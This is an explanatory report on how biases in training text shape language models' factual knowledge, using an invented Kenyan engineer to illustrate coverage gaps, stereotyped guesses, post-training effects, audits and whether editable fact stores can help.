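# Bias in the Factual Knowledge of Language Models, and Whether Editable Fact Stores Can Correct It

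## What does it mean for a model's factual knowledge to be biased?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, and people use them to look up facts, such as who designed a bridge, how many people live in a country or what an engineer is known for. A model can answer many such questions without a search engine or encyclopedia because it has learned a huge number of facts from the text it was trained on. It has also picked up that text's gaps, mistakes and stereotypes. A model's factual knowledge is biased when what it gets wrong, leaves out or mentions depends systematically on which people, places or groups the facts are about, rather than varying at random. *Facts as Experts* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2020) proposes connecting the model to a separate store of facts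 that people can read and correct, which would be a partial remedy.

### How facts get into a model

*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) defines the training task as predicting the n-th word in a sequence of n words, or estimating the conditional probability P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages: pre-training, which runs for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples, and post-training, in which developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good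 answers.

Wanjiru, an invented civil engineer born in Nyeri, Kenya, designed the Mill Road footbridge, and few people outside her town have heard of her. If the training text contains the sentence "Wanjiru designed the Mill Road footbridge", training adjusts the model's parameters so that "Mill Road footbridge" becomes slightly more probable after "Wanjiru designed the". The effect of one such adjustment will probably be lost among billions of others. If hundreds of pages repeat the fact in different wordings, the model can later complete the sentence and can usually answer a question about it too.

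A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can state from its parameters alone. In an early test, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) gave fill-in-the-blank statements to BERT, a model of that period, and found its factual knowledge competitive with that of older systems for extracting facts from text. BERT had learned some types of fact much more readily than others. A model's capacity for facts is also limited. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites measurements of roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which would give a model with 8 billion parameters room for some 2 to 4 gigabytes of facts. A web-scale training text is far larger than that, so the model has to leave out much of it.

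Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for how it behaves. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines factual knowledge as the ability to answer short questions correctly without external tools. Tests of parametric knowledge, such as the parametric part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), therefore turn web search off. This restriction matters a great deal, because models score nearly perfectly on the hard short questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) when they can use tools.

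### Triples and knowledge bases

The other way to hold facts is to write them down one at a time. Verga and colleagues use the standard form, a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Charles Darwin, born in, United Kingdom). Wanjiru would need at least three:

- (Wanjiru, born in, Nyeri)
- (Wanjiru, occupation, civil engineer)
- (Mill Road footbridge, designed by, Wanjiru)

A knowledge base stores facts in a form like this, and people and programs can search and change them. The largest open one is Wikidata, which held about 1.65 billion statements in early 2025. Volunteers edit it, and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts it.

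Anyone can search Wikidata for Wanjiru, see that she has no entry, and add one. A model's parameters aren't divided into entries, so no one can check for her or add her in the same way. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call knowledge explicit when people can read, cite and revise it apart from the model that produced it, and implicit when it exists only in the model's parameters or in the temporary activity of the network. They describe explicit knowledge as inspectable, editable, composable, transmissible, verifiable and attributable. Knowledge can have all six properties and still be unfair or incomplete, and they note that written records are selective because a community writes down what it judges worth keeping.

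### Four kinds of bias

Suppose someone asks a model about Wanjiru. The answer can be biased in four ways, and a triple can express only some of them.

| Kind of bias | What the model outputs | Can a triple express the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | "Unknown", though it describes comparable British engineers in detail | Yes, as a missing triple |
| Repeated falsehood | The director of her firm, a man, designed the footbridge | Yes, as a wrong triple |
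| Stereotyped guess | A biography that calls her "he" throughout | The single answer yes, the tendency behind it no |
| Selection or framing | Her marriage and children at length, the footbridge in half a sentence, all of it true | No |

A coverage gap is a difference between groups in how much a model knows about them. No one expects a model to know about every engineer, so knowing nothing about Wanjiru would show a gap only if the model knew more about engineers of her standing in other countries. Models apparently do know more about some of those engineers. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi et al., 2026) found that on matched questions about official statistics, the strongest models scored 66–79% for Britain and the United States, while no model scored above 31% for Nigeria.

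Showing that a model lacks facts about a particular person takes some care, since it may write a fluent biography of someone it has no facts about. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about a named person, giving the person's role and field and inviting the reply "unknown". A separate model judged the answers and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that was not in the question. For Wanjiru, "She has worked on infrastructure in Kenya" would get no credit. By this measure, only about one model in eight recognises a gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, while nearly all describe a popular open-source tool in detail. Models tend to recognise things that have their own names, so the footbridge might do more than any prize to make Wanjiru known to them.

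A missing answer may also make a model seem to know less than it does. Calderon and colleagues distinguished facts a model has encoded, which it can reproduce when given the original surrounding text, from facts it can recall when asked an ordinary question. The leading models had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 25–33% without first working through intermediate steps. Rare facts were only slightly less likely to be encoded than popular ones, but much less likely to be recalled. So some apparent gaps in coverage are failures of recall. It is hard to say how many, because every fact in the test came from a Wikipedia page, and Wanjiru doesn't have one.

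A model can learn a repeated falsehood even when there is plenty of text on the subject. Suppose a newspaper credits the footbridge to the firm's director and a dozen sites copy the article, so that the false sentence now outnumbers the true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training fits a model to the distribution of its text, and that large collections of text inevitably contain errors and half-truths. The fit depends on how often a statement appears, regardless of whether it is true. This is still the easiest of the four faults to write down, because the triple (Mill Road footbridge, designed by, the director) is wrong and the correction replaces its object. One misattributed bridge is only an error, but it becomes part of a bias when such errors regularly give men credit for women's work.

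When a model doesn't know a fact, it may guess from a stereotype. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, for whom a model may write "peasant" where the text referred to a particular individual. The generic answer is the better guess when the real fact is rare. Kalai and colleagues argue that common ways of scoring models also encourage guessing, because a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. A model asked about an engineer with no recorded gender may therefore guess "he".

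Such a guess may not match the real proportions. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) had models generate names for people in various academic disciplines. In Persian, the names for engineering were heavily male, and one model produced no female names, although women make up about 70% of engineering and STEM graduates in Iran.

This kind of bias is hard to fix with triples. Adding (Wanjiru, gender, female) supplies the missing fact and may well stop the model from calling her "he", but it doesn't help with the next engineer whom nobody has entered. The tendency to guess "he" applies to everyone the store leaves out, so no list of facts about individuals can correct it. Developers also can't simply remove everything to do with gender, because some of it is factual. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes factual gender, as in woman/she, from stereotyped gender, as in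 nurse/she, and found the two severely entangled inside the models it examined.

Selection and framing concern which true facts an answer contains, in what order and at what length. If the model devotes four sentences to Wanjiru's family and half of one to her bridge, a fact-checker will find no errors. Sometimes the cause is an omission, which can be described as a missing triple. But the imbalance can remain even when all the relevant triples are present and correct. There is less direct evidence on framing than on the other three. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports an observation by the makers of a text-comprehension dataset that Wikipedia often mentions women under several names, such as maiden and married names. These names are accurate, but including them ties a woman's entry to her marriage.

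### Why a true difference is not a bias

Suppose that most engineers in Kenya are men. A model that outputs this is correct, and Wanjiru herself might want to cite the fact. The model goes wrong when it treats the proportion as information about her in particular.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and judged that 32 treat every difference between groups as a defect. They argue that a fair model must recognise some differences. For example, American law has applied the military draft to men and not to women, and a model that denies this to be even-handed is wrong about the law.

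Their remedy starts by sorting tests into three types. Descriptive tests concern the world as it is, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests concern what ought to be done, and depend on stated values. Correlation tests don't specify which of these is meant. For example, the prompt "The woman worked as…" doesn't indicate whether the completion should reflect the labour market or an ideal. Only descriptive tests measure factual knowledge directly. The Persian name test is a correlation test, and it bears on facts mainly because its results can be checked against the graduate figures.

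Wang and colleagues then built eight multiple-choice benchmarks, four descriptive and four normative. Each has 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they do not, and the possible answers are one group, the other group, or no difference. Two scores go with them:

- DiffAware = A / (A + B + C), where A counts correct answers to the questions with a real difference, B answers naming the wrong group, and C answers of "no difference".
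- CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E), where D and E count answers that name one group or the other although the two are alike.

A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that always reports a difference, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 on DiffAware but 0.5 on CtxtAware, so both scores are needed to detect both faults. Two 2024 models that looked almost perfectly fair on older benchmarks seldom scored above 0.75 on either measure. Instructing models to be unbiased generally lowered DiffAware further. In some cases, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation answered after such an instruction that neither sex was.

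The cause of these failures is disputed. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut when they must spot a difference and decide what follows from it in one step. Splitting the two steps gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. However, the study used only the normative half of the suite, because a wrong answer to a descriptive question might come from a missing fact. The earlier finding about factual knowledge therefore still stands, but its cause remains uncertain.

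### The 2020 complaint

Verga and colleagues made three criticisms of facts that exist only in a model's parameters. Such facts are opaque, because an observer cannot easily tell whether the model reached a correct answer by reasoning, exploiting a statistical quirk of the test, or memorising the exact answer. They go stale because the parameters stay fixed while the world changes. The facts are also biased. Verga and colleagues claim in their abstract that knowledge stored as parameters will "inevitably exhibit all of the biases inherent in the source materials", and web text contains huge amounts of sexist, racist and incorrect assertions. If the model instead read from an outside store through an explicit knowledge interface, people could insert facts from sources they trust.

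The complaint about bias motivated the experiments, but they measured question answering and the replacement of facts, not bias. Taken literally, the sentence is also too strong, since a model with limited capacity cannot keep everything in its sources, including every bias. It also omits errors that come from training itself. Kalai and colleagues show that pre-training would produce false statements even from error-free text, so a model can be wrong about Wanjiru in ways that no source ever was, and cleaner sources would not fix those errors.

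Outside stores are now common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists access to external databases of recent facts among the ways developers keep deployed models up to date. This addresses staleness fairly directly, but it is a separate question whether moving facts into a readable store corrects bias or only moves it to the people who fill the store or the software that searches it. A model that reads a Wikidata entry for the Mill Road footbridge can name its designer, but if no volunteer has written that entry, the model has only its parameters to rely on and will probably still call Wanjiru "he".

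## How do biases in text get into the weights?

The guess that Wanjiru is a "he" comes from pre-training, which adjusts a model's parameters until its word probabilities resemble the frequencies in its training text. Those frequencies can misrepresent the world, and even when they are accurate, they describe groups rather than her as an individual.

### What training minimises

The quantity that pre-training reduces is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai and colleagues write as

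L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of the training text, p̂ is the model's distribution, and E is an average over passages x from the text. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to passages that occur in the text, regardless of what is true in the world outside it.

Suppose that 60% of a country's translators are women, but that 80% of the pronouns for translators in the training text are "she". Let q be the probability the model gives to "she" when it has nothing else to go on. Its average loss, in natural logarithms, is

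L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.8, where the loss is at its minimum of 0.500. A model that gave the true figure of 0.6 would have a loss of 0.592, so further training would move it away from the true figure and towards 0.8. With any number of possible words, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. This is because the loss equals the entropy of the text, which the model can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's and is zero only when they match.

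Real models only approximate this minimum. Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data, but they show why a base model, which has had only pre-training, should come close in aggregate. If scaling the probabilities of all its more probable outputs up or down would lower the loss, training hasn't reached a minimum.

A second distortion can arise when the model turns probabilities into words. Suppose the model writes one sentence about each of 100 translators, 60 women and 40 men, and has no information about any of them individually.

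| How the model chooses the pronoun | Women called "he" | Men called "she" | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She" 60% of the time, as in reality | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| "She" 80% of the time, as in the text | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Always the likeliest word | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Always choosing the most likely word gives the fewest mistakes, so it would score best on plain accuracy. But every mistake would be about a man, and anyone reading the hundred sentences would conclude that the country has no male translators. Correcting the text wouldn't help, since "she" would still be the most likely word at 60%.

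Most chatbots sample their words, and a "temperature" setting controls how strongly they favour the likelier ones. If there were only two possible words, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the likelier one's chance of being chosen from 80% to 94%. Badhe and colleagues point out that common sampling methods also exclude the least likely words, which often include the correct answer to a question about a rare fact.

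*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares how often 220 occupations appear with female and male words in a model's training text and in its output. The model was OLMo, whose entire training text, a corpus named Dolma, is public. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in Dolma, and women made up a smaller share there than in US labour statistics. The researchers collected over 3 million responses from the base model and two tuned versions, using prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] …". The base model's gender proportions correlated strongly with Dolma's, but its output mentioned women slightly less often than Dolma did.

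The loss argument predicts the correlation. The slight amplification is harder to interpret, because the count for Dolma included any gendered word in the same sentence as the occupation, even if that word referred to someone else.

### What people don't write down

Text would misrepresent how often many things happen even if every sentence in it were true. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) introduced the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. The text described people as late about fifteen times as often as on time. The United States had more than a thousand motorcycle crashes for every plane crash in 2006, but the text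 mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

They attribute this to writers trying to be informative and interesting. Writers don't usually mention that a man has two legs, because readers assume it. The same applies to biographical facts. A writer who has called someone a Canadian citizen will probably not add that she was born in Canada, but will mention it if she was born in Egypt. By the same reasoning, writers may specify "a woman engineer" but hardly ever "a male engineer". Counts of these phrases would then overstate women's share of the profession, even where counts of pronouns understate it. So reporting bias doesn't always work against the smaller group, and its direction depends on what writers expect readers to assume.

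How often a statement appears in text is also a poor guide to its quality. Gordon and Van Durme describe an evaluation of 480 general statements extracted from text by a program. Judges preferred statements the program had found at least twice to those it had found once, but further repetitions made no difference. Explicit stores can also be biased by which facts get recorded. Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that period in its records were.

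Language models generalise from related sentences, so they could estimate how common things are more accurately than raw counts of mentions do. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models they tested did so for frequent things that people rarely mention. But the models overestimated very rare things, which made the corpus's bias worse.

### How often a fact must appear

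A model may not give a fact in its answers even if the fact is in its training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The count is rough, since only about 60% of the documents they checked by hand had relevant information.

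To test whether matching documents in the training data caused the higher accuracy, researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every document that matched a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had many matching documents. It hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had mostly failed on them too.

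Those models are now old, and larger ones recall many more rare facts, but recall still depends on model size and on how often a fact appears in the training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 16 percentage points in correct answers. Newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones of the same size, although newer small models reason much better than old ones. In the most obscure tier, the strongest models answered 22–28% of questions correctly, some of them probably by luck. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably give the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, who is probably better documented online than Wanjiru.

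The lower figure in the estimate of 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). Allen-Zhu and Li trained models only on biographies of invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how many bits were needed to store the facts about each person (roughly 48, excluding the name). The models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

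Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bits per parameter, could hold more than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. So lack of space alone doesn't explain why such models fail to retain so much. Other text in the training data can greatly reduce how much they retain. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of useless text for each part of biography, capacity for the biographies fell by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times.

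Adding a marker to the start of every biography, much like a web address that identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold. The model learned which source was worth storing without explicit instruction. In real training, this probably favours people with entries in well-known reference works over people who appear only on a local news site.

Badhe and colleagues list several reasons why training loses rare facts. The expected adjustment to the weights from a fact is proportional to the fact's share of the text, so a fact that appears 10 times produces about a thousandth of the adjustment of one that appears 10,000 times. Later training on other text can then overwrite it. Models also read text in chunks called tokens, and while common English words are usually single tokens, rare names are split into several that the model has to learn to connect. Finally, a network represents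 more features than it has room to keep separate, and the overlap degrades the rare ones most.

### Why an obscure person gets a stereotyped guess

The loss argument also explains what the model predicts when it hasn't learned a person's own facts. If it can't distinguish one little-known engineer from another, it has to give all of them the same probability of "he", and the loss is lowest when that probability equals the share of their pronouns in the text that are "he". If that share is, say, 85%, training pushes the model toward 85% for Wanjiru too, until her own facts have appeared often enough for the model to treat her separately.

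Some facts, such as birthdays, can't be inferred from patterns in the text. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Those mistakes can fall on any date. When a model guesses someone's gender, nationality or occupation, it can follow patterns in the text, so its mistakes tend to favor the same answers, and missing knowledge becomes bias.

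*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) examined which wrong answers models give when asked for the birthplaces of more than 13,000 basketball players, the directors of films and the performers of songs. Only 13% of GPT-3.5's wrong birthplaces were distinct, because it kept giving the same cities. The typical wrong city had Wikipedia pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the typical correct one. The result was less clear for films, where the typical wrong director was more obscure than the right one. Across the three datasets, between 40% and 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones. The models also assigned high probabilities to their wrong answers, averaging 0.765 over six models and all three datasets.

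A well-known fact can also displace a lesser-known one that the model has learned. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the rate of such errors rises with the logarithm of how much more popular the dominant fact is. If the director of Wanjiru's firm appears in many articles about bridges, that alone could make his name a likely answer to a question about her bridges.

Models can also guess facts from people's names. *E-BERT* (2019) showed that the model BERT could often infer a person's language this way, for example that someone called Jean Marais spoke French, without having learned anything about the person. The paper made a standard test of factual knowledge harder by deleting questions whose answers the name gave away. This removed 56–63% of the questions on nationality, native language and language used. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) includes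 guesses about people who don't exist. For instance, GPT-2 XL completed a sentence about the citizenship of the fictitious "Hirashima Hideyoshi" with "Japan".

This complicates the prediction about Wanjiru, whose name is a woman's name among the Kikuyu of central Kenya. A model trained on enough Kenyan text may correctly guess "she" from the name alone, without having learned anything about her. The same method would fail for an engineer whose name rarely appeared in the training text.

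### Do word counts cause the answers?

A model might give the answer that is most common in its text because it has learned the fact, or because it is relying on the word counts themselves. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate the two in 32 models of the BERT type. All had learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, which the researchers could search. They considered three shortcuts for completing a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in …":

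- **Exact match:** repeat the ending of a sentence that appeared word for word in training.
- **Pattern and object:** give the place that most often follows "was born in", whoever the sentence is about.
- **Subject and object:** give the place that most often appears alongside Obama, which is Chicago, whatever the sentence asks.

Retraining the models on altered text would have been too expensive, so they estimated the effects from the existing models. They drew a graph of which factors they assumed to influence which, and then corrected for common causes with a standard formula:

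P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z

The term do(X) means setting X instead of observing it. For the third shortcut, X is whether an object is the one that appears most often with the subject in the text, Y is whether the model predicts that object, and Z is how often the subject and object appear together, grouped into five bands. The researchers compared each top-ranked object with the second-ranked one for the same subject and sentence. They also wrote 194 sentence patterns for which the object most often found with the subject should be the wrong answer, such as "[X] is not the capital of [Y]".

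The effect of a shortcut is the difference, in percentage points, between the chance of the prediction when X holds and when it doesn't.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 retrained BERTs, average | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

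In untrained models, the subject-and-object effect was below half a point, so the effects in the table seem to come from the text. A model that always answered correctly would also have scored close to zero.

These averages are a poor guide to facts about people. In the 25 retrained BERTs, the subject-and-object effect was 57.6 points for capital cities but only 1.9 for places of birth and 0.01 for occupations. Elazar and colleagues suggest that some effects are small because the models never retained the facts. The pattern-and-object effect was also close to zero for citizenship, perhaps because a person's name is already a better clue. The method also assumes that the graph leaves out no common cause, which nobody can test. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment is stronger evidence on that point because it changed the text, but it measured only whether the model still answered correctly,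 not what it answered instead.

### Which text goes in

Developers choose the text that these frequencies come from. Many start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard much of it. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) describe this process for Portuguese, which accounts for about 2% of the pages in a typical crawl, in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*. They removed 40% of the extracted pages as near-duplicates. They then tried two sets of quality rules from earlier corpora, based on features such as length, punctuation and the share of common words. The MassiveWeb rules removed about 20% of the documents and the C4 rules about 43%.

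They counted documents, not the people in them, so we can't tell from their figures which people disappeared. Even a filter that removes pages regardless of who they describe will lose a larger share of the facts about obscure people, because those facts appear on fewer pages. If every page has a 43% chance of removal, independently of the others, a fact on a single page is lost 43% of the time, a fact on three pages 8% of the time, and a fact on ten pages almost never. In practice, the risk for Wanjiru is probably higher, because three pages from the same small-town website are likely to share whatever feature triggered the rule.

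Filtering also has benefits. Allen-Zhu and Li's result on useless text implies that a cleaner corpus helps a model retain the rare facts left in it. Removing duplicates should also weaken the effect of a falsehood repeated across identical documents, such as a dozen copies of the article that credited the footbridge to the director, although reworded versions would remain.

Almeida and colleagues cite a large audit of text, speech and video datasets in which material from South America made up less than 0.2% on average, with no sign of recent improvement. They also note that FineWeb2, a web corpus covering more than a thousand languages, lacks the scores for educational content that its English predecessor had. Developers value Wikipedia for its quality, but Thaler and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that fewer than 18% of its biographies were of women.

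Switching to another corpus may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts that were rare in one of five English corpora tended to be rare in the others. They ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each corpus, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97, even though different groups had collected the corpora by different methods.

### What post-training changes

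Post-training can change these answers considerably. In Thaler and colleagues' study, the two tuned versions of OLMo mentioned women more often than the base model did, but still associated women with stereotypical occupations.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer version, OLMo 3, through three stages of post-training. The first trains the model on example answers, the second on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third on tasks whose results a program can check. At each stage they had the model write stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. A second model then judged the gender of each character. (On stories where the researchers had specified it, this judge was right 90.5% of the time.)

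Compared with the base model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 after the second and 3.14 after the third. If the odds became 3.14 times as high in every occupation, an occupation where the base model wrote about women 50% of the time would go to 76%, and one at 10% would go to 26%. The model would write about women more often in every occupation, but the ranking of occupations by their proportion of women would stay the same. This is roughly what the study found. The final proportions of women were higher than those in US labour statistics, except in the most male-dominated occupations. *More Women, Same Stereotypes (2025)* found a similar excess in other models. Of 106 occupations, 35 had women in more than 80% of the stories, and only 5 had men in more than 80%.

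It isn't clear where the additional women come from. Gadhia and colleagues searched the example answers from the first stage and found only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too few to account for the change. Most of the 15 occupations appeared there mainly with men. The base model of OLMo 3 already wrote about women more often than labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked. Thaler and colleagues had found the opposite in the original OLMo, but the prompts and the training text both differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they show that counting words in a corpus isn't enough to predict a model's answers.

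Post-training also reduces some errors copied from the text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, as Kalai and colleagues note. It can also make a model decline to answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that the share of correct answers fell from 73.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.9% for Opus 4.8, and attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals, not to lost knowledge. If a user asks about Wanjiru, "I don't know" is better than a wrong biography, but it adds no facts about her, and a model asked for a story about an engineer will still give the engineer a pronoun.

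Stating a person's gender doesn't remove every difference either. When Gadhia and colleagues included it in the prompt, post-training made the stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. The stories about women became only slightly more varied after the first stage, and after the later two stages their variety did not differ significantly from the base model's. A fact store that supplied (Wanjiru, gender, female) could therefore correct her pronoun but still leave her story much like those about other women.

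## Can stored facts be inspected, and what do audits find?

Anyone with a copy of an open model can print all of its parameters, but the printout for an 8-billion-parameter model would be a list of numbers, none labeled with Wanjiru's name. To learn what the model stores about her, an auditor has to run it and examine either the text it produces or the numbers it computes along the way.

### Why weights can't be read like a table

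A toy memory with four weights shows the difficulty. Suppose it represents every person and town as a pair of numbers: (1, 1) for Wanjiru, (1, −1) for the director of her firm, (4, 2) for her birthplace, Nyeri, and (2, −4) for his, Leeds. It computes a birthplace (a, b) from a person (x, y) with two sums:

a = 3x + 1y

b = −1x + 3y

For Wanjiru the sums give (4, 2), which is Nyeri, and for the director they give (2, −4), which is Leeds. No single weight stores Wanjiru's birthplace, and all four (3, 1, −1 and 3) contribute to both answers. If she came from a town with the code (2, 4) instead, that one difference would change all four weights, to 2, 0, 0 and 4.

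The two facts don't interfere with each other here because the codes for the two people are at right angles. When each code is a pair of numbers, only two codes can be at right angles to each other, so a third person's birthplace would generally interfere with the others. Real models use far longer lists of numbers and many layers, but they also have to store facts about millions of people.

This overlap seems to matter when researchers edit a model's weights. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, tested a method that rewrites a single fact in the weights and found that facts about related subjects changed about 21% of the time.

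### Asking in words

The simplest audit is the fill-in-the-blank test, but its result can depend on how the auditor words the sentence. "Wanjiru designed the …" and "The designer of the Mill Road footbridge is …" concern the same fact, but a model may complete one correctly and fail on the other.

This effect can be large for marriages. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) had the model GPT-4o-mini write out millions of facts, including 318,000 statements that one person was another's spouse. Only 8,000 of these had a matching statement in the other direction. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a later model, GPT-4.1, could supply 100 such missing counterparts when asked directly. It gave the right spouse 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time, and an invented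 answer 78% of the time.

Asking a model to describe its own knowledge is no better. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities, it answered that it probably knew more about Chinese ones. But the facts extracted from GPT-4.1 covered more than three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones.

### Probing the numbers inside

While a model processes the word "Wanjiru", each layer represents it as a list of numbers, called a hidden representation. A probe is a calculation used to extract a fact from that list. A known flaw of ordinary probes is that they can detect information that has no effect on what the model writes. For example, a probe might detect "engineer" in Wanjiru's representation even if the model never uses it.

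Hernandez and colleagues designed a method, REMEDI, to find directions that do affect the output. It learns a matrix W and a vector b for changing the representation of a person or thing:

h_new = h_entity + W h_attribute + b

Here h_attribute is the model's own representation of a phrase such as "plays the oboe". Training adjusts W and b until inserting h_new for "John" makes "the concert hall" a likely ending for "John went to work at". To inspect an unedited model, the researchers then measure how far its representation already points in that direction:

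score = h_entity · (W h_attribute + b)

If a false attribute scores higher than the true one, they predict that the model will answer wrongly.

The test used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. REMEDI's predictions matched the model's actual errors with a coefficient of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained directly on examples of the model's errors reached 0.93. So the representations contain a good deal of information about whether GPT-J will be right, but REMEDI recovers only a little of it. The classifier recovers more but doesn't identify which wrong fact the model will state.

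In another test, the researchers gave GPT-J a sentence from a real biography, with only the person's first name, and had it choose among 28 occupations. It was right 55% of the time. After a sentence about Anita's law office, it wrote that Anita was a nurse. This matters for fact stores because supplying a relevant fact in the input doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, although newer models are much better at this than GPT-J.

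### Extracting a whole knowledge base

Fill-in-the-blank tests and REMEDI both need an auditor to decide in advance which facts to test. Hu and colleagues call the resulting distortion availability bias, a term from psychology for relying on whatever comes to mind. An auditor who takes a list of engineers from Wikipedia will never ask about Wanjiru. Their alternative, GPTKB, makes the model supply the subjects as well as the facts:

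1. The researchers name one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and ask the model for what it knows about him as triples. The prompt suggests more triples for famous subjects than for obscure ones.
2. The model sorts the objects of those triples into named things, such as MIT, and other values, such as dates.
3. Each new named thing joins a queue and becomes the subject of another request.
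4. A program merges relations and classes that have different names but similar meanings, such as "isA" and "instanceOf".

The first run followed this chain for ten steps and took 27 hours. It queried GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million names and got facts about 2.9 million of them. The choice of Bush hardly matters, because well-known subjects are so densely connected that almost any starting point leads to the same subjects.

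The method turned up subjects and relations that a test built from Wikidata would have missed. About 63% of the subjects had no Wikidata entry, and the model produced 342,000 triples about historical significance and 24,000 about hobbies, though Wikidata had no relation for either. But some of the new subjects were made up. After listing some numbered agents that do appear in fiction, the model would continue with made-up ones such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72".

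Wanjiru could also be missing from GPTKB even if the model could answer a direct question about her. The procedure can reach her only if the model mentions her in a fact about something else, such as her firm or Nyeri, and a model listing notable people from Nyeri will probably start with someone more famous. A single request also leaves out facts. When the researchers repeated the request about Bush 100 times, 52 answers averaged 21 triples and another 32 averaged 38.

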